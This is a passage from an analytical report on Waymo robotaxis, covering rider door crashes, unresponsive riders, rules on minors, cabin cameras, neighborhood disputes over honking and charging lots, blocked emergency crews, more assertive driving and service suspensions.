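Operators have to report many of their crashes to the federal regulator, and the reports show that door crashes vary. According to one report to NHTSA (2024), a cyclist in a San Francisco bike lane hit the rear door of a Waymo that had stopped to drop someone off in September 2024, and later went to an urgent care clinic. Another report to NHTSA (2024) describes a similar crash with a minor injury in Los Angeles in November. Doors on the traffic side are also a hazard. A rider in San Francisco opened a door on the driver's side into a passing car, according to an August report to NHTSA (2024).

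Some passengers get out away from the planned drop-off point. Waymo reported to NHTSA (2025) that in June 2025 a passenger in San Francisco ended a trip early while the car was waiting at a red light. The car turned on its hazard lights and treated the traffic lane as the drop-off point. The front passenger door hit a cyclist who was riding between that lane and the vehicles at the curb. The cyclist had minor injuries and left by ambulance. In another crash reported to NHTSA, a passenger opened the door while the car was in a queue at a light.

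All four crashes with a known time happened between 9 p.m. and 12:30 a.m. Darkness, tiredness and alcohol could each have contributed, but four reports are too few to show a pattern, and robotaxis may drop off many people during those hours.

*Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, covers 45 serious crashes between February and August 2025. In three of them, about 7 percent, a rider opened a door into a bicycle or scooter. The newsletter's next review, *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), covers 78 crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag up to mid-March 2026. At the earlier share, about five of them would be door crashes, but the review doesn't identify any. Six of the crashes into stopped Waymos happened during pickups or drop-offs. Four of these were rear-end collisions, but the other two may have involved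 a door, so the figures don't establish a decline in door crashes.

Searching the reports for the word "door" doesn't give a reliable count of incidents in which robotaxi riders opened a door, because it also finds incidents involving other cars' doors. In Phoenix in January 2025, people in another car opened their doors into a passing Waymo, according to a report to NHTSA (2025). A useful rate would count only incidents in which the robotaxi's own riders opened a door, and divide by drop-offs rather than miles, since a car can drive any number of miles without a door opening.

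Door crashes are also a small part of the danger that cars pose to cyclists. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a Waymo study, found that the company's driverless vehicles had fewer injury crashes with cyclists than its benchmark for human drivers. A fleet could therefore be safer for cyclists overall but more dangerous to them than taxis at drop-offs.

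Understanding AI argues that the three door crashes clearly weren't failures of the driving software. The steering and braking didn't fail, but choosing where to stop is also part of driving, and at the San Francisco red light the software allowed a rider's bad choice.

### The Hanki lawsuit

Jenifer Hanki's June 2025 lawsuit concerns where a Waymo stopped. On 16 February 2025, she was riding in the bike lane on 7th Street in San Francisco when a passenger in the stopped car opened a rear door in front of her, according to Bay Area Bicycle Law (2025), whose lawyers represent her. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1537* reports her further allegations that the car had stopped at a curb where stopping is forbidden, and that a second Waymo had crossed into the bike lane and cut off her escape. She says she hit both the door and the second car and suffered brain, spinal and soft-tissue injuries.

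The database places the first car beside the bike lane, while road.cc reports that it pulled over into the lane. Hoodline reports that the passengers told Hanki they had received no alert. The suit alleges a malfunction, a failure to engage or a design flaw. These are one side's claims, but Waymo's records should show whether the alert sounded.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told Understanding AI that a stop in a forbidden place can be judged by asking whether it was lawful or by asking "would a taxi stop here?" The second test is generous to robotaxis, because they have no driver to watch the mirror while passengers get out.

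### Doors left open and doors opened too early

A rider who walks off without closing the door can strand an empty car. Software can detect the open door but can't close it, so operators pay gig workers to do it. Until someone arrives, the car has much the same effect on traffic as one stopped by a cone, although nobody meant to stop it. Passers-by could close the door in a second if they realized that this would let the car drive on.

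Opening a door too early is more dangerous. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, opened the door of a Waymo traveling at 35 mph and got out while it was still moving. The car braked hard but ran over his right foot at 4 mph and stopped on it. Emergency crews lifted the car off more than eight minutes later, and his foot wasn't broken.

Staying still after a crash is usually sensible. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a woman about 20 feet when it pulled over after hitting her, and Understanding AI suggests that this may have led Waymo to make its software more cautious about moving. In Scottsdale the same caution kept a boy's foot pinned under a car. A driver would have heard him shout and could have rolled the car off his foot.

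### Riders who don't wake up

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a six-minute ride home in Los Angeles in 2025. A remote employee tried to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Nearly an hour after the car had arrived, firefighters opened the door and asked if he was all right.

Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of* reports that during the first trials, San Francisco agencies told the state regulator that Cruise staff had called 911 three times in a couple of months for riders who didn't respond. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, or 11 a month. Austin officials put San Francisco's total for 2025 at 250, though San Francisco wouldn't give Bloomberg a figure.

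If the remote employee can't tell whether a rider is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. About 3 percent of the calls end with a trip to the hospital, which would be three of the 99. The city therefore responds to about 33 calls for each rider taken to the hospital, mostly to wake riders whom a taxi driver could have woken by touching their shoulder. The calls are still useful because nobody can tell in advance which riders will need the hospital.

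Kasendar paid only his $8 fare and said the episode made him more likely to use Waymo. If other riders are equally reassured, more of them may let themselves doze off. That would be a clear case of behavioral adaptation, and it would create more work for ambulance crews.

Monitoring has also helped in a medical emergency. In December 2025, a woman gave birth in the back of a Waymo on her way to a San Francisco hospital. The car flagged "unusual activity", and a remote employee called her and then 911.

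### Rules on minors

Waymo offers linked accounts for teenagers in some cities, but its January 2026 plan required anyone under 18 in California to ride with an adult account holder. According to a San Francisco Chronicle headline from that month, which the union included in its exhibits, parents were letting teenagers ride without an adult.

In 2016, Uber and Lyft both barred unaccompanied minors, and the plans they gave the state relied on drivers to enforce the rule. An Uber driver could ask a young-looking passenger's age, cancel the trip and report the account. Lyft drivers were to ask for the passenger's name and check it against the app. Neither method was strict, but both put an adult face to face with the rider before the car moved. A robotaxi has no driver to make these checks, so a parent can order the ride and a child can get in alone.

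Checking identity documents would close that gap, but Uber objected in 2016 that it would expose riders' personal details and exclude people without photo identification, a group that one study had put at up to 11 percent of US citizens. Uber also pointed out that a driver who discovers that a rider is a minor might do best to finish the trip, because the street outside could be riskier. Ordering a 14-year-old out of a robotaxi at night could also put them at risk, so most of the enforcement has to happen before or after the ride.

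A ban also makes it harder for the company to identify teenage riders, because a teenager using a parent's account looks like an adult. If the teenager has a linked account, the company can adjust how it monitors the ride. But open access puts more teenagers in cars without an adult, and the Scottsdale case shows that one of them can create a safety risk within seconds.

### Why trials miss this behavior

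Waymo tested its door alerts on employees and on "Trusted Testers", members of the public it had selected, according to Waymo's *Keeping riders and other road users safe with Safe Exit features* (2023). Both groups have reasons to behave well, because employees want to keep their jobs and selected riders can lose their access. They also know that the company wants their opinion of the alerts, so they are probably more likely to notice them than a drunk passenger would be.

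Even a large trial can mislead if it has the wrong mix of riders. Suppose very drunk people fall asleep and can't be woken on one ride in 1,000, and everyone else on one in 100,000. If 1 percent of trial riders are very drunk, the trial's overall rate is

0.01 × 1/1,000 + 0.99 × 1/100,000 ≈ 2 in 100,000.

If the share among the paying public is 10 percent, the rate is about 11 in 100,000, more than five times as high. The increase in this invented example comes entirely from a change in who is riding, not in how anyone behaves.

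A company could recruit drunk volunteers to test its cars, but it can't ethically ask children to open doors in traffic. People who perform for an audience are also hard to recruit. Riley Walz's trick of sending 50 Waymos to one street was worth doing because the public would see it. A tester bound to the company would have had little reason to try it.

Small trials also miss rare events. If 100,000 rides pass without a certain kind of incident, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, 500,000 rides a week would produce 15 such incidents a week.

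### What Chinese riders do and expect

Passengers interviewed by Deng and He described the robotaxi cabin as a semi-private space. They chose the music, opened the windows and talked more freely than they would in front of a driver. One said the car felt like the one "I ordered", whereas a ride-hailing car belongs to its driver. But some avoided doing anything private when they knew the car was recording. The researchers also found trash and bad smells in several cars, though some interviewees thought robotaxis were cleaner than ordinary taxis.

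Some risks arose because the service was inflexible. Many cars stopped only at fixed points, which users compared to invisible bus stops, and one man described running after a car that had driven past him. Another chose his own drop-off point in the app, but 200 m of guardrail separated it from the sidewalk. A human driver would have seen the guardrail and gone farther, but the car let him out there, and he had to walk along the road with cars passing beside him.

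Passengers also expected an obvious way to get help. On one ride, the car slowed so much that a researcher on board panicked and wanted to get out, but could see no emergency button. The researcher eventually found a phone icon, and a remote safety driver stopped the car. The safety instructions also conflicted, with a video telling riders to press an emergency button to release the door and a sign on the door telling them to pull the handle twice.

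All 18 interviewees were between 19 and 29, and people rarely volunteer their own misbehavior to a researcher. The larger Wuhan survey in *From Trial to Deployment* (Cai and Wang, 2026) has a similar gap, since more than 80 percent of its 336 respondents were in their twenties or thirties and 40 percent had never used the service. Neither study provides much evidence about children or frail older passengers.

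### Cabin cameras

Waymo uses its cabin cameras to check that cars are clean, find lost property, help in emergencies, see whether riders follow the rules, and improve its products. Staff can look at the footage to check cleanliness or when they detect unusual activity.

The cameras are easiest to justify when a rider can't ask for help. An employee who can see that a rider is breathing may be able to avoid an unnecessary 911 call, and one who sees a seizure can call sooner. Several of the Chinese passengers accepted recording for safety, to recover lost items or to catch people smoking. One thought recording was less intrusive than having a driver in the car who might remember the conversation.

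Others worried about leaks and about who could watch. A company can keep, copy or lose a recording, whereas a driver's memory of a trip fades. One passenger asked whether dispatchers could look into any car at any time or only after something had gone wrong. Another wrongly believed that the camera was only for calls and didn't record. People can hardly consent to monitoring they misunderstand, and a passenger who did understand it pointed out that he had no realistic way to opt out.

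Fees can replace some of the watching. Waymo charges $50 if riders report their own mess and $100 if the next passenger reports it first. For a rider who cares only about the money, confessing is cheaper when

100 × r > 50,

where r is the chance that the next passenger complains. That requires r to be above one half. But Transport Topics notes that many riders put up with some mess, so the honest rider may often be the one who pays more. Cameras raise the chance of getting caught, which is one reason a company would want to keep them on.

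Cabin cameras do little to prevent crashes caused by riders opening doors. By the time a remote employee saw a rider reach for the handle, the two seconds available to prevent a crash would have passed. The information that could prevent it comes from sensors that face the street, so a company could improve its door alerts without recording anyone inside. Checking whether a sleeping rider is breathing, however, requires a camera that watches the rider closely.

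## Effects on neighborhoods and local opposition

After a robotaxi drops off its passenger, it has to wait, charge or drive to the next pickup, often on residential streets at night. One car doing this bothers few people, but a fleet of several hundred needs depots, and its software may send many cars to the same block at the same hour. Both can disturb residents even if every car drives well.

Some nuisances grow in proportion to the number of cars. Twice as many cars backing into charging bays make twice as many reversing beeps. Others grow faster because they depend on cars meeting each other. A lot with n cars contains

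n × (n − 1) / 2

pairs of cars, which is 45 pairs for 10 cars and 780 for 40. If every pair were equally likely to get in each other's way, four times as many cars would cause about 17 times as many conflicts. Cars at opposite ends of a lot rarely meet, so the real increase is probably smaller, but crowding also leaves each car less room to maneuver.

Shared software can make this worse because it can rank the same street first for every car in a fleet that needs somewhere to wait, whereas human drivers pick different streets.

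### The honking lot in San Francisco

In 2024 Waymo's cars parked and recharged between rides in a lot at Second and Harrison streets in San Francisco. Randol White, who lived next door, had expected them to be an improvement on the baseball crowds that used to park there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024). Then the cars began honking at each other at all hours. Another neighbor, Russell Pofsky, says in KFSN's *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars* (2024) that they woke him more often in two weeks than anything had in the previous 20 years.

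Waymo traced the noise to a safety feature that makes its cars honk when another vehicle backs toward them. The honk can alert a distracted driver but serves no purpose when the other vehicle is also a Waymo. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reports that the honking began on 28 July and that engineers updated the software at least twice. A resident, Sophia Tung, set up a 24-hour livestream of the lot on 5 August, which drew viewers from as far away as Europe.

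Waymo's first fix changed how its cars behaved inside the lot, but the honking moved to the streets outside. The Verge's *Waymo's robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake* relays Tung's account that several cars missed the lot that night, drove into a cul-de-sac beside her building, backed up and honked. Waymo closed the cul-de-sac to its cars and held an ice cream social for the neighbors. After a couple of quiet days, too many cars returned at once and a line formed on the road. One reversed toward the next, which honked and reversed too, and the same thing happened down the line.

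A Waymo director apologized on Tung's livestream. White had complained to the company without getting a reply, and said it was like "yelling into the void".

White found the honking funny at first but maddening two weeks later, the opposite of habituation. He still supported Waymo, used the service and felt safer cycling near its cars than near human drivers. A pollster would probably count him as a supporter, even though he was annoyed enough to talk to the press.

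### Empty cars on quiet streets

In spring 2026, residents around Battleview Drive in northwest Atlanta noticed empty Waymos circling their cul-de-sacs. One resident estimated that 50 came through between 6 and 7 one morning, according to Straight Arrow News' *Empty Waymo self-driving cars are going in circles in these Atlanta cul-de-sacs*. If each car drove in and out, one would have passed the houses every 36 seconds on average. A television reporter who visited around midmorning saw one Waymo, with someone in the driver's seat (Channel 2 Action News' *Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, keep circling cul-de-sac* (2026)).

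A resident of an Atlanta neighborhood tried to keep Waymo's cars out with a sign warning of children playing, and eight of the cars got stuck trying to turn around. Waymo told Fox News that it positions cars where people often hail them, and that it had worked with its fleet partner to fix the routing (*Waymo driverless cars overrun Atlanta neighborhood*).

ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026) describes empty Waymo cars parking in Westchester, a Los Angeles neighborhood near the airport. Chuck Hudson, a resident, said that half a dozen to a dozen a day stopped in front of his house from May 2026, some at 1 or 2 a.m., with headlights shining through his windows. Another resident, Stephanie Herrera, didn't seem to mind, saying the cars were "usually" in and out. Hudson complained to Waymo and to his councilmember, Traci Park,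 who said the practice broke city rules. Waymo stopped parking on his block and, according to Park, agreed to stop throughout Westchester.

Waymo argued that parking between trips reduces congestion and empty driving, which is plausible. An empty car must park, circle or return to a depot, and each choice affects different neighbors. If Waymo keeps its cars off one street without reducing the number waiting nearby, they will wait on another street.

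### The charging lots in Santa Monica

The longest of these disputes is over two Waymo charging lots on Broadway in Santa Monica, near Los Angeles. Waymo began using them under city permits in November 2024, according to *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse with surprise lawsuit*. Neighbors complained of reversing beeps, humming, workers talking at night, flashing lights and traffic in an alley.

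The city was slow to act. In April 2025, officials said noise was a matter for state agencies, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo and Santa Monica will go to court over public nuisance allegations* (2025). In November, the council voted 6–0 to declare the lots a public nuisance and ordered Waymo to stop using them between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. Waymo refused and sued the city on 17 December, and the city countersued a week later.

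The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Court halts overnight charging operations at Waymo facilities in Santa Monica* (2026) lists Waymo's attempts to reduce the disturbance. Waymo said it had made its cars quieter after consulting federal regulators and had switched off most of their lights during overnight charging. Its charging partner, Voltera, wanted new entrances so that cars wouldn't have to drive the length of the alley. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Santa Monica residents, citizens group join legal fight against Waymo 'nuisance'* (2026) adds that Waymo claimed it had paid for noise barriers. The city said Waymo had rejected several compromises short of closing the lots overnight.

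Waymo also accused some people of honking late at night, imitating vehicle noise with smoke detectors and blocking the road in ways that interfered with the cars' sensors. If that is true, opponents caused some of the disturbance, and a recording from the street wouldn't show how much of the noise came from the cars. The city's announcements describe the noise but don't give its level in decibels.

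On 27 July 2026, Judge Bradley Phillips ordered the lots closed overnight until the trial. He wrote that both sides' efforts to reduce the noise, lights and traffic had not been enough "to eliminate the public nuisance", according to the Santa Monica Lookout's *Waymo Can Operate Lots Overnight for Now* (2026). He weighed the harm to residents against Waymo's losses from the overnight closure, not against the value of its whole service. Waymo could still offer night rides with cars charged during the day, as the City of Santa Monica noted in *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026).

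Waymo replied that the order might restrict rides during the most dangerous hours on the road, which it says are midnight to 4 a.m. The local figure cited in support is that about 22 percent of serious or fatal pedestrian crashes in Los Angeles happen between 9 p.m. and midnight. That is a high share for three hours, but two of those hours are before the 11 p.m. closing time, and all three are before the midnight to 4 a.m. period.

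The order was in force for 18 days. An appeals court suspended it temporarily on 14 August, and in September extended the suspension until the appeal ends. The ruling quoted in *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (Hall, 2026) only delays enforcement of the earlier ruling, although Hall writes that the court "overturned" it. No court has yet finally decided whether the lots are a nuisance.

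### Blocked streets and emergency crews

Robotaxis that stall together can delay traffic across a whole district, while a depot disturbs only the people next to it. SFCTA reports that Waymos stalled during San Francisco's December 2025 power cut delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. There may have been other cases. The city's transportation agency, SFMTA, told the state regulator that San Francisco's records couldn't provide a comprehensive view of the effect on emergency response.

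Waymo apologized at a hearing before city supervisors and cited a surge in requests for remote assistance. Suppose 1,500 cars ask for help at once, 50 employees answer, and each request takes two minutes. The last car then waits

1,500 / 50 × 2 = 60 minutes.

If the same requests were spread evenly over a day, they would take up about 4 percent of the employees' time, and hardly any cars would wait. A company with enough staff for normal days can therefore have far too few for a blackout.

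On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. Waymo had restricted pickups and sent an employee to the city's emergency center, but its cars still blocked intersections, and some drivers were stuck behind them for over three hours, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a New York Times report. Several cars ran out of power, and traffic kept tow trucks from reaching them. Waymo said several factors had caused the congestion. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that big crowds are normal in a large city.

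Four days later, the federal regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. It rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare cases and demanded meetings to hear how companies would fix the problem.

### Early objections in San Francisco

Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analyzed 325 comments sent to California's Public Utilities Commission between February 2020 and August 2023, when the commission was deciding whether robotaxis could charge fares in San Francisco. Many described near misses, blocked traffic or the lack of a driver to make eye contact with. One person had waited 20 minutes on a bus behind a stalled robotaxi, which would add up to 13 hours of lost time if 40 people were aboard. Others objected to surveillance, or to companies experimenting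 on residents without their consent.

Nordhoff counted a sentence toward a theme if it contained at least two of the theme's keywords. Dangerous encounters and missing communication each had 76 sentences, and congestion had 52. These counts are unreliable. Only one sentence counted toward support for robotaxis on safety grounds and none toward illegal driving, although the paper quotes several comments on each. A supporter who complained that human drivers ignore pedestrians in crosswalks would also add to the count of objections, because "pedestrian" and "crosswalk" are both keywords for missing communication.

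The comments are better evidence of what people objected to than of how many objected. If 35 percent of a city strongly opposed robotaxis, as a poll found in San Francisco in 2023, and strong opponents were five times as likely to comment as everyone else, they would write about 73 percent of the comments. Nordhoff notes that later comments may echo earlier ones. Many of the complaints concerned Cruise, which stopped operating in San Francisco a few months later.

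By 2025, strong opposition in San Francisco had more than halved. Understanding AI's *Waymo's investments in San Francisco may be paying off* reports that locals barely notice Waymo's cars, though this is one reporter's impression. Ridership has also grown, but a popular service can still face local opposition. Waymo claims it provided 50,000 trips in Santa Monica in November 2025, the same month the city council voted unanimously against its overnight charging (The Independent's *Waymo sues Santa Monica for trying to stop it charging driverless cars*).

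### Drivers and unions

Some drivers oppose robotaxis because they fear losing income, a concern that quieter cars and better routing can't address. California's robotaxis gave about 357,000 rides a week in September 2026. If a full-time driver gives 80 rides a week, and every robotaxi ride replaced a ride with a driver like that, the fleet did the work of about 4,500 full-time drivers. The real number is probably lower, because some riders would otherwise have taken a bus, driven themselves or stayed at home.

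Unions opposed Waymo's expansion into more California counties, arguing that it would lower labor standards, but the state commission approved it in August 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I feel safer around a Waymo.'* (2026), 29 organizations had supported the company. Its supporters included a cycling group's director and a legally blind woman who had taken 644 rides and valued traveling without a male stranger driving.

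Organized labor also opposes Waymo in Boston, New York, Seattle and Washington, according to *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* (2026). Unions may find it easier to keep robotaxis out of a city than to remove them, because a city without the service has no regular riders to defend it.

Taxi drivers in Wuhan, China, raised the same economic objection in 2024, complaining that cheap robotaxi rides from the technology company Baidu were taking their customers. China doesn't allow independent unions, so drivers there have fewer ways to get robotaxis restricted.

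### From complaint to restriction

| Dispute | Start | Result | Time taken | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honking lot | July 2024 | Software changes | Under three weeks to the first fix | Waymo |
| Atlanta cul-de-sacs | March 2026 | New routing | About two months | Waymo and its fleet partner |
| Westchester parking | May 2026 | Agreement to stop parking there | Under two months | Waymo, after a councilmember intervened |
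| Santa Monica lots | November 2024 | Overnight ban, now suspended | 20 months | Court |
| California freeways | 5 November 2026 | Freeway ban | Six days | State motor vehicle department |

Waymo conceded quickly when it could solve the problem by changing its software or parking elsewhere. It went to court over the charging lots, which are harder to replace. The freeway ban was less sudden than it appears in the table, because similar incidents had occurred on 18 May. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the ban followed an incident in a construction zone and, a day later, a Waymo's attempt to get around highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Video of the second incident spread widely. The department called the repeated incursions into construction zones "an imminent hazard" and will keep the ban until Waymo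 shows that it has fixed the problem.

The outcome also depends on who has legal authority over the cars. California cities can't withdraw a robotaxi company's permit, but they can enforce nuisance law against a parking lot. Santa Monica said its case was never about whether the cars belonged there, and it has since adopted rules for charging sites. Austin has less leverage because Texas law bars cities from regulating automated vehicles. After a Waymo blocked an ambulance there, officials called a safety meeting that the company declined to attend, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Ambulance in Austin, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026).

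Complaints from emergency crews can reach the state more directly. California planned rules for July 2026 that would require companies to answer emergency workers within 30 seconds and clear their cars from an area on request, according to AI Directory's *First responders say Waymo robotaxis delays emergencies*.

### Fewer crashes as an answer to neighbors

Waymo answered the complaints in Atlanta partly by saying that its service reduces traffic injuries. It may, but circling an empty cul-de-sac doesn't prevent injuries. Zipper (2026) skeptically describes a broader version of this argument, in which any rule that slows robotaxis down effectively kills people. The strength of that argument depends on how much a particular rule increases the miles people drive themselves.

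Suppose closing a charging site overnight cancels 500 five-mile robotaxi trips a night, and human drivers make all of them instead. The closure then shifts 912,500 miles a year to human drivers. If human drivers have one serious-injury crash every 5 million miles, and robotaxis have 94 percent fewer, as Waymo claims, the closure causes about 0.17 extra serious-injury crashes a year, or one every six years. That harm could outweigh a few nights of broken sleep, but perhaps not years of poor sleep in dozens of homes. If Waymo can charge the cars by day and keep running the trips, it would avoid most of the extra crashes.

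Polls are consistent with the claim that most residents get used to robotaxis, but they can miss opposition from people who live beside depots. If 1 percent of a city's voters live beside a depot, a poll of 802 voters will include about eight of them. All eight could turn against robotaxis without changing the result by more than the margin of error.

### Testing whether density increases opposition

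Waymo says that unusual incidents are becoming less frequent as it expands. The Star reports three recalls for software problems between December 2025 and mid-August 2026, after three in the previous 22 months. Recalls per month rose to about 2.75 times the earlier rate while the fleet grew more than fivefold, so recalls per car fell, although recalls are only a rough measure of how often something goes wrong. Residents, however, experience the total number of problems on their street, not the rate per car.

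To see how opposition changes with density, researchers would need to survey the same households repeatedly and count how many robotaxis pass or stop on each block. They could then fit

complaints per household = k × (robotaxi passes)^a,

where k sets the overall level. If a is above 1, complaints grow faster than traffic. If it is between 0 and 1, each additional pass causes fewer complaints than the last, as it would if people were getting used to the cars. The surveys should ask about sleep and support for restrictions as well, since complaints alone can mislead.

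In San Francisco, reports of driverless cars obstructing emergency vehicles fell after Cruise stopped operating, according to The Verge's *Driverless car chaos in SF is on the decline*. The drop suggests that a smaller fleet causes less nuisance, but it doesn't show whether residents' opinions changed.

Waymo's suspension of freeway rides in November 2026 could provide better evidence. In five metropolitan areas, trips that used freeways now have to take surface streets or not happen. Researchers could compare how complaints changed there after the suspension with how they changed in cities such as Denver and Las Vegas, where Waymo had not offered freeway rides. They would need Waymo's trip records to see which streets received the extra cars.

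## How operators, police and lawmakers respond

Waymo could reroute empty cars and stop its parked cars from honking without making anyone less safe. Stopping people from taking advantage of its cars is harder, because the caution these people exploit also protects pedestrians. An operator has five main ways to respond, and each has a side effect.

| Choice | Benefit | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
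| Drive more assertively | Less delay, and less reward for pushing in | Surprises people who have learned that the car yields |
| Signal intent more clearly | Fewer hesitations and misunderstandings | A signal that the car will yield also tells pushy people that they can go |
| Make the cars less recognizable | People treat them like any other car | Emergency crews and wary pedestrians can't pick them out |
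| Avoid certain places and times | Gets cars away from danger quickly | Riders lose the service, and opponents may learn how to stop it |
| Record and prosecute | Deters repeat offenders | More surveillance, with little effect on crowds |

A car can save a lot of time at a busy four-way stop by being a little more assertive. Suppose it gives way at each contested turn with probability g. On average, it gives way g/(1 − g) times before it gets through, which is nine times if g is 0.9 and once if g is 0.5. At four seconds a turn, lowering g from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the average wait from 36 seconds to 4, although the car still gives way half the time.

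Signals work by changing p, the pedestrian's estimate of the chance that the car will yield. A light that shows the car will yield raises p toward 1, which helps both hesitant and pushy pedestrians. The car can lower p without driving at anyone by using a light or a slight forward roll to show that it is about to go. But people come to rely on such signals, and the Leeds experiment showed that this reliance is dangerous when a signal is wrong.

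If robotaxis looked like other cars, pedestrians would again be unsure whether the next car would yield. Suppose robotaxis made up 2 percent of traffic and always yielded, while human drivers yielded 80 percent of the time. The next car would then have an 80.4 percent chance of yielding, which is too low for a pedestrian to step out under the 95 percent rule. But riders have to find their car, and a police officer directing traffic needs to know that it has no driver. California now requires companies to give emergency crews pictures of their vehicles or another way to identify them, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

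### Waymo's more assertive driving

In 2025, Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo couldn't have expanded in San Francisco without the change (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking a lane. Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get around it, as a human driver would.

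Ludwick wouldn't comment on specific violations. Waymo says it designs its cars to follow the rules of the road and to come to a full stop.

Other road users describe a larger change. In an NPR interview, KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley says Waymos used to let the other driver go whenever two cars reached a four-way stop together, but are now more likely to take their turn when they arrive first. Her article describes one that set off alongside the car in the next lane instead of waiting, then changed lanes without signaling. Marc Schreiber was on a crosswalk when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front.

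Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid taking them downtown after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now thinks they maneuver at least as well as Uber drivers, although they sometimes pass alarmingly close to other cars. The evidence for rolling stops is the weakest, because it comes from a resident who heard about one from a friend.

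These accounts agree on the direction of the change but can't show its size. Waymo doesn't seem to have published how often its cars yielded before and after the change, and independent observers have mostly counted other things. San Francisco gave Waymo 589 parking tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 by mid-July 2026, or about 11, 80 and 145 a week (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*). But the fleet was also growing, and parking tickets don't measure how the cars merge or start. The most common offense was stopping in spaces reserved for vehicles such as tour buses.

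Crash reports provide better evidence, though only about the worst outcomes. In 48 of the 78 serious crashes that Understanding AI reviewed from August 2025 to March 2026, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Six of those Waymos were yielding at the time. Nearly all the mistakes Waymo's cars made came from being too cautious. In October 2025, one entered a freeway by mistake and stopped in the right lane. A driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

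The serious crashes therefore don't suggest that assertive driving had made the cars dangerous. Smaller harms could still have occurred, since a pedestrian who jumps out of the way leaves no crash report. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, but close calls are weak evidence of a trend without a count of uneventful encounters.

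### Violations that followed

One night in September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were discussing how Waymos had begun to drive more like humans. Just then, a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over, and a Waymo employee apologized through the car's speaker.

More serious reports came from Texas. FOX 4's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in Dallas* describes Austin police reports of robotaxis failing to follow officers' hand signals and driving around barricades, as well as videos of Waymos illegally passing school buses. In Dallas, a Waymo ran a red light that the company said was "heavily dimmed". Federal investigators were examining at least 16 crashes in the state involving automated vehicles.

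The new driving style doesn't explain all of these problems, because failing to detect a red light is a different mistake from pushing into a gap. The two kinds of mistake can be hard to separate, as in the recall over freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes, which may have acted together: the software failed to recognize the construction zone, or it put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The second would be an error of judgment, but not an attempt to save time.

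In the November 2026 video of the highway patrol incident, the Waymo came dangerously close to a patrol car, then signaled as if to pass, as an impatient driver might. It may have been driving too assertively, or its software may have misinterpreted what the patrol cars were doing. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited the construction zones, not a change in driving style, as the reason for its freeway ban.

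### Leaving the streets during unrest

Protesters burned Waymo cars on 8 June 2025, and by the next day the company had suspended service in downtown Los Angeles and was suspending it in part of San Francisco (SiliconANGLE's *After cars destroyed in protests, Waymo suspends operations in parts of LA* (2025)). It was also coordinating with Los Angeles police (KFI AM 640's *Waymo Suspends Downtown LA Service After Self-Driving Cars Torched* (2025)). By 13 June it had paused service across Los Angeles ahead of the weekend's "No Kings" protests against President Trump. The suspension also covered San Francisco, Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, according to Audacy's *Waymo robotaxis suspended during No Kings protests*.

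A suspension like this temporarily shrinks the operational design domain because of what people might do to the cars, not because the cars can't handle the roads. Waymo told CBS News that its cars "happened to be present" and that it didn't think anyone had intentionally targeted them (*Waymo expands car service suspension ahead of weekend protests in LA* (2025)). Waymo's account is hard to reconcile with reports that people ordered the cars to the scene. If they did, closing the area to bookings stopped them from ordering more.

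Waymo also suspends service in bad weather. In November 2026 it paused rides in the San Francisco Bay Area after several days of talks with the city's mayor about approaching storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Several of its cars had stalled in heavy rain the week before. Unlike a weather suspension, suspending service after an attack could encourage more attacks, because opponents could notice that an attack in one city interrupted service in five and try to repeat it. There is no evidence that anyone has tried this, and the Los Angeles protests were about immigration.

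Since July 2026, California officials have been able to order companies to clear their vehicles from an emergency area within two minutes. A car moving at 30 km/h covers 1 km in that time, enough to leave most emergency scenes, but it might not move at all in a traffic jam like the one in San Francisco on 4 July.

### Citing a car with no driver

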